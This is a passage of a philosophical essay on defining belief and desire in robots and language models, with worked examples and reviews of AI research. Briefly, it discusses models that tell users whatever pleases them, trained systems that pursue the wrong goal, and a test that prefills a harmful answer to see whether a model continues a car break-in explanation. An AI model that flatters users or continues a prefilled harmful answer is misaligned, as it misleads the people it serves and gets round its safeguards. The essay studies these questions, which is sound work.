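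But only the robot together with its training program has adapted. The robot itself might have only a fixed reflex both before and after retraining. The thermostat would also pass if an engineer retrained it with a reward for keeping the room at 20 degrees. We also learn from retraining which reward shaped the policy, but not what the finished system pursues. Levine notes that systems trained to maximise a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal, especially when they later work in different conditions.

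A robot that kept learning while it worked would be a better case, because it would adapt without help. But an engineer would have to make the sensor reading differ from the battery's charge to find out which one the robot pursued, as with Whyte's test for basic desires.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, reads Kenton and colleagues' definition as a formal use of the intentional stance. He gives two conditions for an AI system to have agency: it is useful to describe the system in terms of states such as beliefs and goals, and the system adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. He regards these conditions as essentially equivalent. The example of the robot with an out-of-date map suggests that they aren't, because the robot adapts badly, yet the engineer still explains its failure by its goal and its false map.

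### Scoring behaviour against a possible goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) asks how well a possible goal explains a system's behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), begins with a causal model of the situation and a utility function U that stands for the possible goal. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, we find the policies that reach that level while being as random as possible. Call the whole set Π_U. For a system that makes one decision among n actions, its policy π has the score

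MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[log π′(a | o) − log(1/n)]

Here a is the action, o is what the system observes before acting, and E_π averages over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. The score measures how much better we predict the system's actions by supposing that it pursues U, to some degree, than by guessing at random.

Suppose the charger is equally often on the left and on the right, the robot observes which, and U is 1 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise. The policies in Π_U turn towards the charger with some fixed probability q. If the robot really does so 80% of the time, q = 0.8 predicts it best. Using logarithms to base 2, the score is

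0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

A robot that always turns towards the charger scores 1 bit. A robot that tosses a coin scores 0. A robot with a jammed wheel also scores 0, because it reaches the charger half the time.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lets us define the utility function over variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as where a robot ends up, so we can't make a system count as goal-directed just by rewarding it for whatever it does. The score is also zero for any variable that the system can't influence, so a robot that can't affect the weather can't count as pursuing sunshine.

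The measure uses the true chances from the causal model, not the robot's beliefs. Suppose someone moves the charger to the other aisle every night and the robot's map is always a day late. Every morning, the robot looks for the charger in the wrong aisle. If we compare it only with policies that do at least as well as chance, it scores 0. If we also include policies that do worse than chance, q = 0 predicts its behavior perfectly and it scores 1 bit. A robot with an accurate map that avoided the charger would also score 1 bit. To tell the two robots apart, we would need to know what each one's map showed.

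*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes extending the measure to utility functions that take a neural network's internal states as input. This might help if we can say what those states represent.

### Defining belief by the goal

Other researchers begin with goals and define belief. Ward and colleagues did so in a 2023 paper on deception, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out their definition. An agent believes a proposition φ if

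1. it acts as though it observes that φ is true, and
2. it would act differently if it observed that φ is false.

If an agent would act the same way whether it observed φ to be true or false, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it believes φ.

The word "observes" may already presuppose belief. In Sobel and Copp's view, perceiving *that* something is so implies believing it, and on Ward and colleagues' account an agent has no false beliefs about what it directly observes. Researchers can avoid the word by saying that the agent acts in a certain way when it receives a certain input, and they can test this by changing the input and watching whether the behaviour changes.

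This restatement still assumes that the system reads its inputs correctly. The robot that avoids the parcel with an inverted map always turns towards the side where its camera shows the parcel. By the definition, it therefore believes that the parcel is where the camera shows it, which rules out the inverted map. Friedl and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly in their own framework, where an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The assumption partly serves the purpose that the principle of charity served for Davidson.

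When researchers can't supply an observation, they need to know the agent's goal to work out how it would respond to that observation. Suppose a robot drives to a charger but can't observe whether the charger works. If its goal is to recharge, it would go to a working charger and not to a broken one, so it acts as though it has observed that the charger works. If its goal is to mark broken equipment for repair, the same trip shows that it believes the charger is broken. Inferring beliefs from goals in this way is circular if we define the goal by what the robot believes will achieve it, so we have to define the goal some other way.

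In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt use the same kind of inference to recover a whole model of the world. Their procedure takes the utility function as one of its inputs. Levine explains the idea with a system that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden trait of the patient determines which one works. Researchers vary how common the trait is, tell the system each time, and note when it switches treatments.

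Suppose treatment A works only on patients with the trait, and we know the system expects treatment B to cure 30% of all patients. The system switches from B to A when half the patients have the trait. Let x be the probability it assigns to A curing a patient with the trait. If the system values all cures equally, it is indifferent when 0.5x = 0.3, so x is 0.6. But if it values a cure by B half as much, perhaps because of side effects, it is indifferent when 0.5x = 0.15, so x is 0.3. As with the football ticket, we would infer different beliefs from the same switch depending on which goal we assume.

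Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, we can recover an approximate causal model from any agent that does nearly as well as possible under every such change. If the agent always does as well as possible, we can recover the relevant part of the model exactly. Levine points out that the theorem doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents this model internally. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel recovers the workings of an environment from an agent that can pursue many different goals in it, but the researchers set those goals. Like the psychologists who kept their rats hungry, they fix the agent's desires to study its beliefs. According to Levine, nobody can recover both desires and beliefs from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

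### Goals as probability distributions

Levine also sets out beliefs and goals together in two mathematical forms. Both begin with the agent's world-model, which gives the probability of each observation x in each hidden state z of the world, and the probability of each next state after an action. The agent's belief q is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Before each observation, the agent uses its world-model to predict the state, which gives a distribution q̄. It then updates on the observation by Bayes' rule:

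q(z) ∝ p(x | z) × q̄(z)

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the form familiar from economics, the agent also has a utility function over complete histories of the world, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its world-model. The rule for updating beliefs doesn't mention utility, so we can define belief first and then use it to define the goal without circularity. But the definition of the goal still takes belief as given, and the world-model can be wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. We can use the definition to predict what the drone will do if it has that map and that goal, but the definition doesn't explain what makes part of the drone's memory a map.

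The other form is *active inference*, which comes from theoretical neuroscience. It represents a goal as a probability distribution g over observations, with high probabilities for what the agent would like to observe. The agent updates its belief by choosing the distribution q, from a limited family, that minimises the *free energy*

F(q, x) = E_q[log q(z) − log q̄(x, z)]

where q̄(x, z) is the probability that the agent gave to that observation and state together before it looked. If the family contains every distribution, the result is the same as with Bayes' rule. Otherwise it is the closest approximation in the family, which is usually easier to compute. The agent chooses a policy π that minimises the *expected free energy*

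G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum measures how surprising the agent's future observations would be to someone who expected g. The term I(zₜ; xₜ) in the second sum is how much information about the hidden state the agent expects to get from each observation.

Suppose our robot's goal distribution gives a full battery a probability of 0.9 and a low battery 0.1. A full battery then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a low one 3.32 bits. The robot expects to find a full battery with probability 0.8 if it goes left and 0.5 if it goes right. The expected surprise is 0.79 bits for left and 1.74 for right, so on this term alone it goes left. But if going right would give it one bit of information about the hidden state of the warehouse, and going left would give it none, the score for right falls to 0.74 and the robot goes right. An observer who ignored the value of information might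 conclude that the robot didn't care much about its battery.

When beliefs and goals are both represented as probability distributions, their form doesn't distinguish them. They differ in direction of fit. When a distribution doesn't match what the agent observes, the agent changes a belief to fit the world, but acts to change the world to fit a goal.

Active inference handles the apparent puddle better than Smith's account did. In an experienced driver's world-model, a dry road on a hot day looks wet about as often as a wet one does. By Bayes' rule, the shimmer then leaves her belief unchanged. On a cool day, her model has dry roads hardly ever looking wet, so the same appearance changes her mind. Her distrust of what she sees is already part of the world-model, so we don't need to add it separately. But the world-model is belief-like too, so active inference explains a whole package of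 states at once, as Lewis's method does, rather than explaining belief by its response to observations alone.

The mathematics also takes the labels "belief" and "goal" as given. If we applied it to the junction robot, the low-battery flag would look more like a belief than a goal, because it changes with each sensor reading, while g stays fixed. The goal would then be somewhere in the fixed wiring of the steering program. This answers the two engineers, but only if we assume that goals don't change. Sue's desire for a 49ers victory changes with the score, so we would have to redescribe it as a fixed desire to back the winning team and a belief about which team that is.

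A goal can't be defined simply as something the agent predicts. Critics of active inference pointed out that an agent that only wanted its predictions to come true could shut itself in a dark, quiet room, where nothing would surprise it. The usual replies are that the agent also values information and that its goal distribution is separate from its predictions. We still need to explain what makes one distribution a goal and the other a prediction, and the explanation has to come from how the agent uses them.

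### Beliefs as causal models

Friedl and colleagues separate beliefs from facts by using two causal models, one for the environment as it is and one for the environment as the agent takes it to be. They illustrate this with a football referee who thinks his linesmen take bribes. In his model, their reports don't depend on whether the player is offside, so he ignores them even though they are in fact always right.

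Following earlier work, including *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that gives a policy for every change in the environment. An agent pursues a goal over a range of conditions if its policy maximises the corresponding utility function in each. They use the *true* causal model to determine whether a policy does this, so the definition of a goal doesn't mention the agent's beliefs. For sufficiently capable agents the omission may not matter much, since Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that these agents' models are close to the truth in the relevant respects.

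Even when an agent is capable, its training may not determine which goal it pursues. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts, all of which are right during training. The system could learn to say whether the code is correct or to give the verdict she would give. Both policies do equally well until the system encounters code with a bug that she would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any system that is capable under the training conditions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions.

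A false belief could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the system is trying to say whether code is correct, but represents the engineer as infallible. It will then repeat her mistakes, as if its goal were to predict her verdict. Under the definition, that is its goal, because the definition depends only on which utility function the policy maximises in the real environment. But to correct this system, we would need to give it evidence that the engineer makes mistakes, whereas a system that is trying to predict her verdict might already know that she does and have no reason to answer differently.

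The table shows what each definition takes as given.

| Definition | Main givens | Is belief among them? |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: belief is what a good ascription says the machine believes | Criteria for a good ascription, the machine's states and inputs | No, if a variable replaces it throughout |
| *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*: desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | Actions and beliefs | Yes |
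| Behaviourist sense: wanting is reaching a target despite obstacles | A range of obstacles and results | No, if we only count results; perhaps, if the system must register obstacles |
| Orseau and colleagues: an agent is a system best described by what it optimises | Possible goals and mappings, with their probabilities | Not by name, but predictions from a goal depend on it |
| Kenton and colleagues: an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects | Changes in what actions do | No, if retraining produces the adaptation; perhaps, if the system must learn of the change |
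| *Measuring Goal-Directedness*: a goal is as good as the predictions it gives | A causal model and a possible goal | No, but false beliefs distort the score |
| Ward and colleagues: belief is acting as though one had observed something | Inputs and, where researchers can't vary them, the goal | No, if "observes" means "receives as input" |
| Levine: a goal is a utility function or a distribution over observations | The agent's world-model | Yes, but its definition doesn't mention the goal |
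| Friedl and colleagues: a goal is what the policy maximises across conditions | The true causal model | No, because the definition assumes a capable agent |

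## Whether language models meet functional tests for belief and desire

Philosophers have recently applied several accounts of belief and desire to large language models, whose apparent beliefs and goals nobody programs directly. A language model takes a text, called its context, and gives every possible next word a probability. A program picks a likely word, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The model's *weights* are numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. Developers first adjust them so that the model predicts existing text well, and then usually adjust them further so that it gives answers people rate highly. The model's *activations* are numbers it computes afresh from each context.

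To tell a model's beliefs from its desires, researchers need to know more than what its activations are about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a model might represent a war because it believes one has started or because a war is its goal. He wants researchers to build systems that log a model's most important attitudes over time, along with the kind of attitude each one is, such as belief or desire.

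To avoid arguing over whether machines have minds, Chalmers speaks of generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat could have if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He doesn't define the kinds of attitude, and he grants that it will take work to state the conditions for having them. He therefore offers no analysis here that could be circular, but anyone who logged the thermostat's setting as a goal would still need a reason to do so. The reading changes with the room's temperature and the setting changes when the owner adjusts it, so we could also describe the setting as representing what the owner wants.

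### Whether their goals are stable enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet five conditions that philosophers have set for representation, none of which refers to desire. On their account, the activations carry information about the world, help to cause the output, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and were selected by training for this role.

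They are more cautious about belief and desire, because nearly every theory of these also requires dispositions to act. They quote Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which mentions the other. This circularity doesn't undermine their project, since they are checking models against existing theories and not proposing an analysis. But anyone who checks a model this way has to attribute beliefs and desires to it together, and many combinations may fit its behavior.

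Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a model that only writes text has too few ways of acting to have beliefs and desires. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets any if the other rejects the split. A version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. This suggests some grasp of the game, but the model might have changed its estimate of what responders accept, or it might have come to care more about them.

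Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, are better evidence. They can break a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts from scratch, and training may have produced a mix of tendencies that depend on the prompt and don't fit into a clear hierarchy of goals.

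The first complication seems the least serious, because an employee who books a flight at her manager's request still wants to book it. The second also applies to people with severe amnesia, who still have beliefs, and some products now keep memories between sessions. The third is harder to answer, because if an agent's tendencies change whenever the prompt does, no single set of desires will explain what it does.

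Murray Shanahan and others have raised this doubt about language models in general, since slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess with a user on Tuesday wants to win, while the agent that writes poetry for her on Wednesday has no interest in chess. The other is that the model has a single goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

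These replies explain the same behaviour with different beliefs and desires. On the first, the model's desires change from Tuesday to Wednesday. On the second, it wants to please on both days and only its belief about what would please changes, much as we could redescribe Sue as always wanting to back the winning team. We might try to decide between the replies by telling the model during the chess game that the user has had a terrible week and would love to win. A model that wants to please should start to blunder. But if it keeps playing well, it may want to win, it may not believe us, or it may think that she would hate to win that way. The second reply also makes the model's other beliefs harder to identify, because the answers of a model that says whatever pleases are poor evidence of what it believes about anything else.

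*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that limited attributions of belief and desire to language models may be warranted, and that they can come in degrees. It treats belief and desire as "shallow" states, which we attribute because of stable patterns of behaviour rather than the underlying mechanism. For example, we conclude that a friend believes eating meat is wrong if she avoids it and campaigns against animal farming, and that a colleague wants to win the lottery if he keeps buying tickets.

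Either conclusion could be mistaken. The friend may only be trying to impress someone, and the colleague may be keeping a promise to a dead relative. So the evidence for her belief depends on what she wants, and the evidence for his desire depends on what he thinks he is doing. This is harmless when we test friends and colleagues, because we usually know a good deal about their other attitudes. We know much less about a language model's other attitudes, so the test is weaker there, even though it isn't meant as an analysis of belief or desire.

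### Desires written in a file

Some systems store what look like beliefs and desires in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village where each villager starts with a written description, adds its experiences to a "memory stream", and uses the language model to plan its day. One villager, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

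Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that all viable *narrow* dispositionalist theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. A dispositionalist theory is narrow if it doesn't require any disposition to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same conclusion about theories on which to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on Stalnaker's definitions and on one by Ruth Barcan Marcus. According to Marcus, someone believes a thing if she is disposed to act as if it were so in certain circumstances, which include *her desires and needs*. Each of these definitions of one attitude mentions the other, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this. They say a dispositionalist must check whether an agent's dispositions, taken as a whole, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

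Circularity does not undermine Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim, because they claim only that language agents have beliefs and desires if a theory of this kind is right. The greater worry is that the tests are too easy to pass. Without the causal connection that Stalnaker added for belief, his definitions fit almost anything that moves about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much simpler systems would qualify on some of these theories. They suggest that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent might have beliefs if its responses to changes in its surroundings helped it to achieve its goals, which is another condition on belief that mentions a goal.

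They also say that the best candidate for a language agent's belief that P is a sentence in the memory stream with the content that P, and that the best candidate for its desire that P is a sentence saying "You desire that P".

An engineer can locate these sentences without using the notion of belief or desire, but it's less clear whether the second kind of sentence is a belief or a desire. Suppose the party-planning villager has the entry "You desire that there be a party". When the villager observes that there is no party yet, the entry stays and leads to more invitations, as a desire for a party should. But if we add an observation that the villager no longer wants a party, and the program deletes the entry, then the entry has behaved like a *belief* about what the villager wants. The engineers who disagreed about the robot's flag faced the same problem, since the result of the test depended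 on which content they gave the flag.

Wide dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a profile of dispositions to behave in certain ways, to enter other mental states and to have certain experiences. On this view, a being with only part of the profile is a borderline case of a believer. A language agent that behaved and reasoned like a believer but had no experiences would be such a case.

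The dispositions to enter other mental states may well involve desires. Someone who believes that the last bus has gone will probably want a taxi, if she also wants to get home. This reliance on desires would be a fault only if the account were meant to reduce belief to something non-mental, and a profile that allows for partial matches can be useful without such a reduction. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also proposed "belief*", a modified notion that sets aside the question of consciousness.

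### Eight marks of desire

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has a full set of cognitive abilities. They take a list of eight marks of desire from an encyclopedia article by Tim Schroeder. On the theories the list describes, a state is a desire if it has enough of the marks, and no single mark is necessary. The table gives the marks in shortened form.

| Mark of a desire that p | Does it mention belief? |
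|---|---|
| The creature is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about | Yes |
| It is disposed to be pleased if it seems that p, and displeased if it seems that not p | Not by name, but "seems" may involve belief |
| It is disposed to believe that p is good | Yes |
| It is disposed to attend to reasons to have p | Not by name, but attending to reasons may involve belief |
| Creatures tend to desire what is good | No |
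| They tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce | No |
| They normally desire pleasure and are averse to pain | No |
| Information about whether p tends to capture the creature's attention | No |

The fifth, sixth and seventh marks use the word "desire", since they describe what desires are usually for. If the list were a definition, we would have to replace the word with a variable, as in a Ramsey sentence. Cappelen and Dever don't need to do this, because they say they aren't giving an account of what desire fundamentally is. They use the list to look for features that a sceptic might say language models lack.

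They consider the objection that desire requires pleasure. Their first answer is that people want some things, such as another 50-kilometre race, without taking pleasure in them. Their second is that pleasure may matter because it motivates, which a state of a model could also do. If neither answer works, they say, we should conclude that language models feel pleasure, since we already have good reason to think that the models have desires. This last answer will not persuade anyone who doubts that language models have desires.

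Someone who already knew what the model believed could still use the first mark to test for desire. Cappelen and Dever suggest that ChatGPT believes things because its training disposes it to say them. But, as with Tom and the cookies, we can infer beliefs from what a model says only if we can assume something about its goals.

Cappelen and Dever do have an independent argument that ChatGPT aims at the truth. People wrote most of its training text intending to say true things, and training kept the weights that did well on that text, somewhat as evolution kept hearts that pumped blood. This argument isn't circular, because it relies on the writers' intentions and not on the model's beliefs. But it is not very convincing, because in the first stage of training a model gets just as much credit for predicting the next word of a lie or a novel. Its history therefore seems to support the aim of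 continuing text plausibly at least as well. Cappelen and Dever would probably reply that ordinary conversations with ChatGPT are better evidence than any theory of where aims come from.

### Conditions on belief that leave desire out

We could avoid relying on what a model wants by looking for its beliefs inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this because the usual methods of measuring people's beliefs work badly on language models. One such method pays people for accurate forecasts. If someone announces a probability of x for rain, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

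1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

which is highest when x = p. With a degree of belief of 0.7, for example, she expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 but only 70 cents if she announces 1. So it pays her to be honest.

This works only if she wants the money. The test relies on a known desire, as it did with the rats' hunger. A language model can't receive the payment, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein added in 2024 that language models don't plan over long periods. Systems such as coding agents now do, but the problem with payment remains.

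They propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. They look for something in the model that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely. The conditions are roughly as follows:

- **Accuracy:** the marks tend to match the facts.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
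- **Use:** the model draws on the marks in working out what to write.

A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a representation that meets the conditions well.

None of the conditions mentions desire. "Use" comes closest, since it concerns what a belief does, but we can describe the output as a string of words without saying what the model wants to achieve by it. Accuracy doesn't require an introduced state either. Herrmann and Levinstein need only compare a large number of marks with the facts, so one persistent false belief, like the driver's on the hot road, is not a problem. Accuracy also helps to exclude goals, because a goal represents how things are to become, which often differs from how they are.

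Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions for identifying a representation that can play the role of belief in a way useful to researchers. They don't claim that every believer must have such a representation. Circularity would matter less here than in a full analysis of belief, but their conditions seem to avoid it anyway. Applying the conditions does require assuming that the model interprets each test sentence as we do. A representation that tracked what most people would say, rather than what is true, might also meet the conditions on subjects where most people are right.

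List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines belief and desire without using either to define the other. Beliefs are representations of what things are like, and desires are representations of a target state to be achieved, or rankings of such states. But "target" and "to be achieved" seem to presuppose the notion of desire. Rankings have a similar problem. A model could rank cities by population without wanting to live in the largest, so a ranking is a desire only if it guides choices, and which choices it guides depends on what the model represents each option as leading to.

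List tests whether a system is an agent by asking whether we can explain it well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If we can, that is evidence that it has them, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't make her able to. A circular description is acceptable in such a test. But List denies that good explanations make something an agent, so he has to rely on his definitions to specify what does, and a disguised use of desire is more of a problem there.

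He also considers the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different users. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that internal states could still play the role of beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting text. This is a reasonable defence of attributing beliefs to models, but it gives less support for attributing goals, since a model can predict what people with many different desires would write without sharing any of those desires.

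### Smith's account applied to a model

On Smith's account, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that not p, while a desire that p endures and moves its holder to bring p about. The following application to language models does not come from Smith or the philosophers discussed above.

Suppose a coding agent has one state with the content that a file contains a certain function, and another with the content that all the tests pass. It runs a command, and the output shows that the file has no such function and that three tests failed. The agent stops trying to call the function and starts editing the code. The first state acted like a belief because it changed when the output contradicted it, while the second acted like a desire because it persisted and led the agent to act.

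The introduced state here is a line of text in the context. An engineer can specify it letter by letter, and nobody would call it a belief. She can also run the agent from the same starting point with and without the line, which is impossible with Nora and the fridge. So the account seems to avoid the circularity that Sobel and Copp found in it.

But a model doesn't accept everything in its context. Suppose a model is marking a pupil's homework and puts a cross next to the sentence "Water boils at 90 degrees at sea level." Its state with the content that water boils at 100 degrees has persisted despite a text that contradicts it, just as the driver's belief persisted despite the apparent puddle. A model can also treat a contrary text as fiction, changing what it writes while the story lasts without changing its belief, if it has one. For example, if the context is a story in which Paris has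 vanished, the model may continue the story accordingly but still answer correctly when someone asks for the capital of France.

We could say that a belief yields to contrary text unless the model treats the text as fiction or error. But treating a text as an error means representing it as false, which sounds like a belief about the text. Listing the features that make models discount a text, such as quotation marks or "Once upon a time", would not be enough to replace this exception. The homework might contain exactly the same sentence as a textbook with a misprint, and the model rejects both because of what it already represents about boiling water. The exception therefore makes the account circular again.

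It is also unclear which of a model's states should disappear when it meets evidence against a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by Grace Helton, who holds that someone believes something only if they can give it up in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so on this view what they store may not be belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from their context, and that the activations can change with the evidence even though the weights do not.

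Smith's test gives a similar result. No text in the context can remove a state stored in the weights, so it fails the test for belief. It usually fails the test for desire too, since storing the information that Paris is the capital of France doesn't move the model to keep Paris the capital. Activations fit the test for belief better, but the model computes them afresh, so "disappears" would have to mean that the state would not have arisen if the contrary text had been there.

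Developers could change the model's weights by training it further on thousands of documents containing the claim that p is false, then check whether the stored state disappears. They could describe this procedure entirely in numbers. But training can also add or remove goals, so the state's disappearance would not show that it was a belief.

### Two explanations of a refusal

A state about what a model will write can make itself true, whereas what the model writes about France has no effect on France. Suppose a chat assistant refuses to explain how to break into a car. We could say that the model wants the assistant not to explain such things, or that it very strongly expects the assistant never to explain them and writes what it expects.

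A robot that shakes hands offers a simpler case of the same ambiguity. The robot expects its hand to move a certain distance, m, and moves it accordingly. When its sensor shows that the other person's hand has moved a different distance, x, it changes its expectation to

m + k(x − m)

where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose it expects 10 centimetres and the person moves 4. If k is 1, the robot now expects 4 and follows the person limply. If k is 0, it still expects 10 and forces the person's hand to go along. If k is 0.5, it expects 7 and pushes a little.

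The expectation seems more like a belief when k is high and more like a desire when k is low, and an engineer can measure k without using either notion. But a low k can also indicate a confident belief, because a robot with a good estimate of how handshakes go should mostly ignore an unreliable sensor. Watching how hard the robot pushes doesn't distinguish the two, because it would move its hand to wherever it expects the handshake to be in either case.

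The refusal is ambiguous for the same reason. A person can expect a stranger to refuse something without affecting what the stranger does, but when a model is writing the assistant's part, its expectation produces the refusal. The two explanations may be nearly equivalent for ordinary conversations, but they can lead to different predictions in unusual ones.

Researchers could apply Smith's test again by writing the first half of the assistant's answer themselves, so that it begins to explain how to open the car. If the model only expects the assistant never to do this, the evidence should weaken that expectation, and the model should continue the explanation. If the model wants the assistant not to explain, it should stop, and perhaps retract what the assistant has said. The result would not be decisive, since the model might also stop because it expects the assistant to correct its own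 mistakes.

A better test would separate the usual words of a refusal from their usual result. Suppose the model learns from its context that a website will publish a full guide to breaking into cars as soon as the assistant writes "I can't help with that". If the model only expects the assistant to refuse as usual, it should write those words. If it wants to prevent the guide's publication, it should use other words. If it wants only that the *assistant* not explain such things, it may not care whether the website publishes the guide, so researchers would also have to vary who gives the explanation.

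Someone could still say that a model that avoids the fatal words merely expects the assistant to act like a person who wants to protect cars. This is close to the view that language models only play roles. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* replies that role play normally presupposes an agent, since an actor's real intention to portray anger explains why his character shouts. A defender of the role-play view can answer that patterns in human writing explain the performance without an agent. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* finds this answer plausible for models that have had only the first stage of training, whose voices and aims shift unpredictably, but less plausible for assistants that keep a consistent character while they use tools and take in new information.

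A functionalist can reply more directly. If the supposed expectation leads the model to choose new means to the same result whenever it gets new information about the effects of its actions, then the expectation functions as a desire, and there is little reason not to call it one.

The website test also depends on what the model believes. A model that writes "I can't help with that" may not want to keep the guide private, or it may have thought the researchers invented the story about the website. To interpret its choice of words, the researchers would need separate evidence that it represented the story as true.

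## Experiments that try to measure a model's goals

Experiments on a model's goals, like the website test, have to hold its beliefs fixed, and experiments on its beliefs have to hold its goals fixed. To do this, researchers have stated facts in the prompt, given the model a goal, trained a belief or an objective into it, or looked for its beliefs in its activations. Each method may already assume something about the beliefs or goals it is supposed to measure.

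### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models value by making them choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

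A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues choose the means and variances that best fit the observed choices, then check how well they predict other choices.

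The fit was better for larger models. The largest ones had cyclical preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The prompt states the outcome and is meant to hold belief fixed, but the model still has to fill in what the outcome implies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It may care less about Americans, or it may represent Americans in danger as more likely to be rescued anyway, so that saving them achieves less. Both explanations fit the same choices, so we can't tell from the fitted utilities which is right.

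Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* suggests that beliefs of this kind affect the utilities. It used 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad result. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations closely matched how likely each was to lead to the good result. The match was much worse when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion. The models seem to value hard work partly because of what they expect it to lead to, so its utility already depends on a belief about its effects.

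Critics have doubted that such preferences are stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that changing the format of the questions can considerably change the cultural values a model appears to have. Mazeika and colleagues tested their method in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different labels for the options. The rankings they got from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same. These findings are compatible, because a ranking of many outcomes can be stable even when many individual answers change.

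The order of the options still affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no confident preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because counting such pairs as 50–50 improves the predictions. They may be right, but a model with no attitude to either outcome could behave the same way.

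Forcing a choice can also make a slight leaning look like a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculate such ratios by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries. If one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, the two curves differ by 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, a model with these utilities would choose to save one Japanese life over one American life only about two times in three. That would still be a bias, but a weaker one than the ten-to-one ratio suggests.

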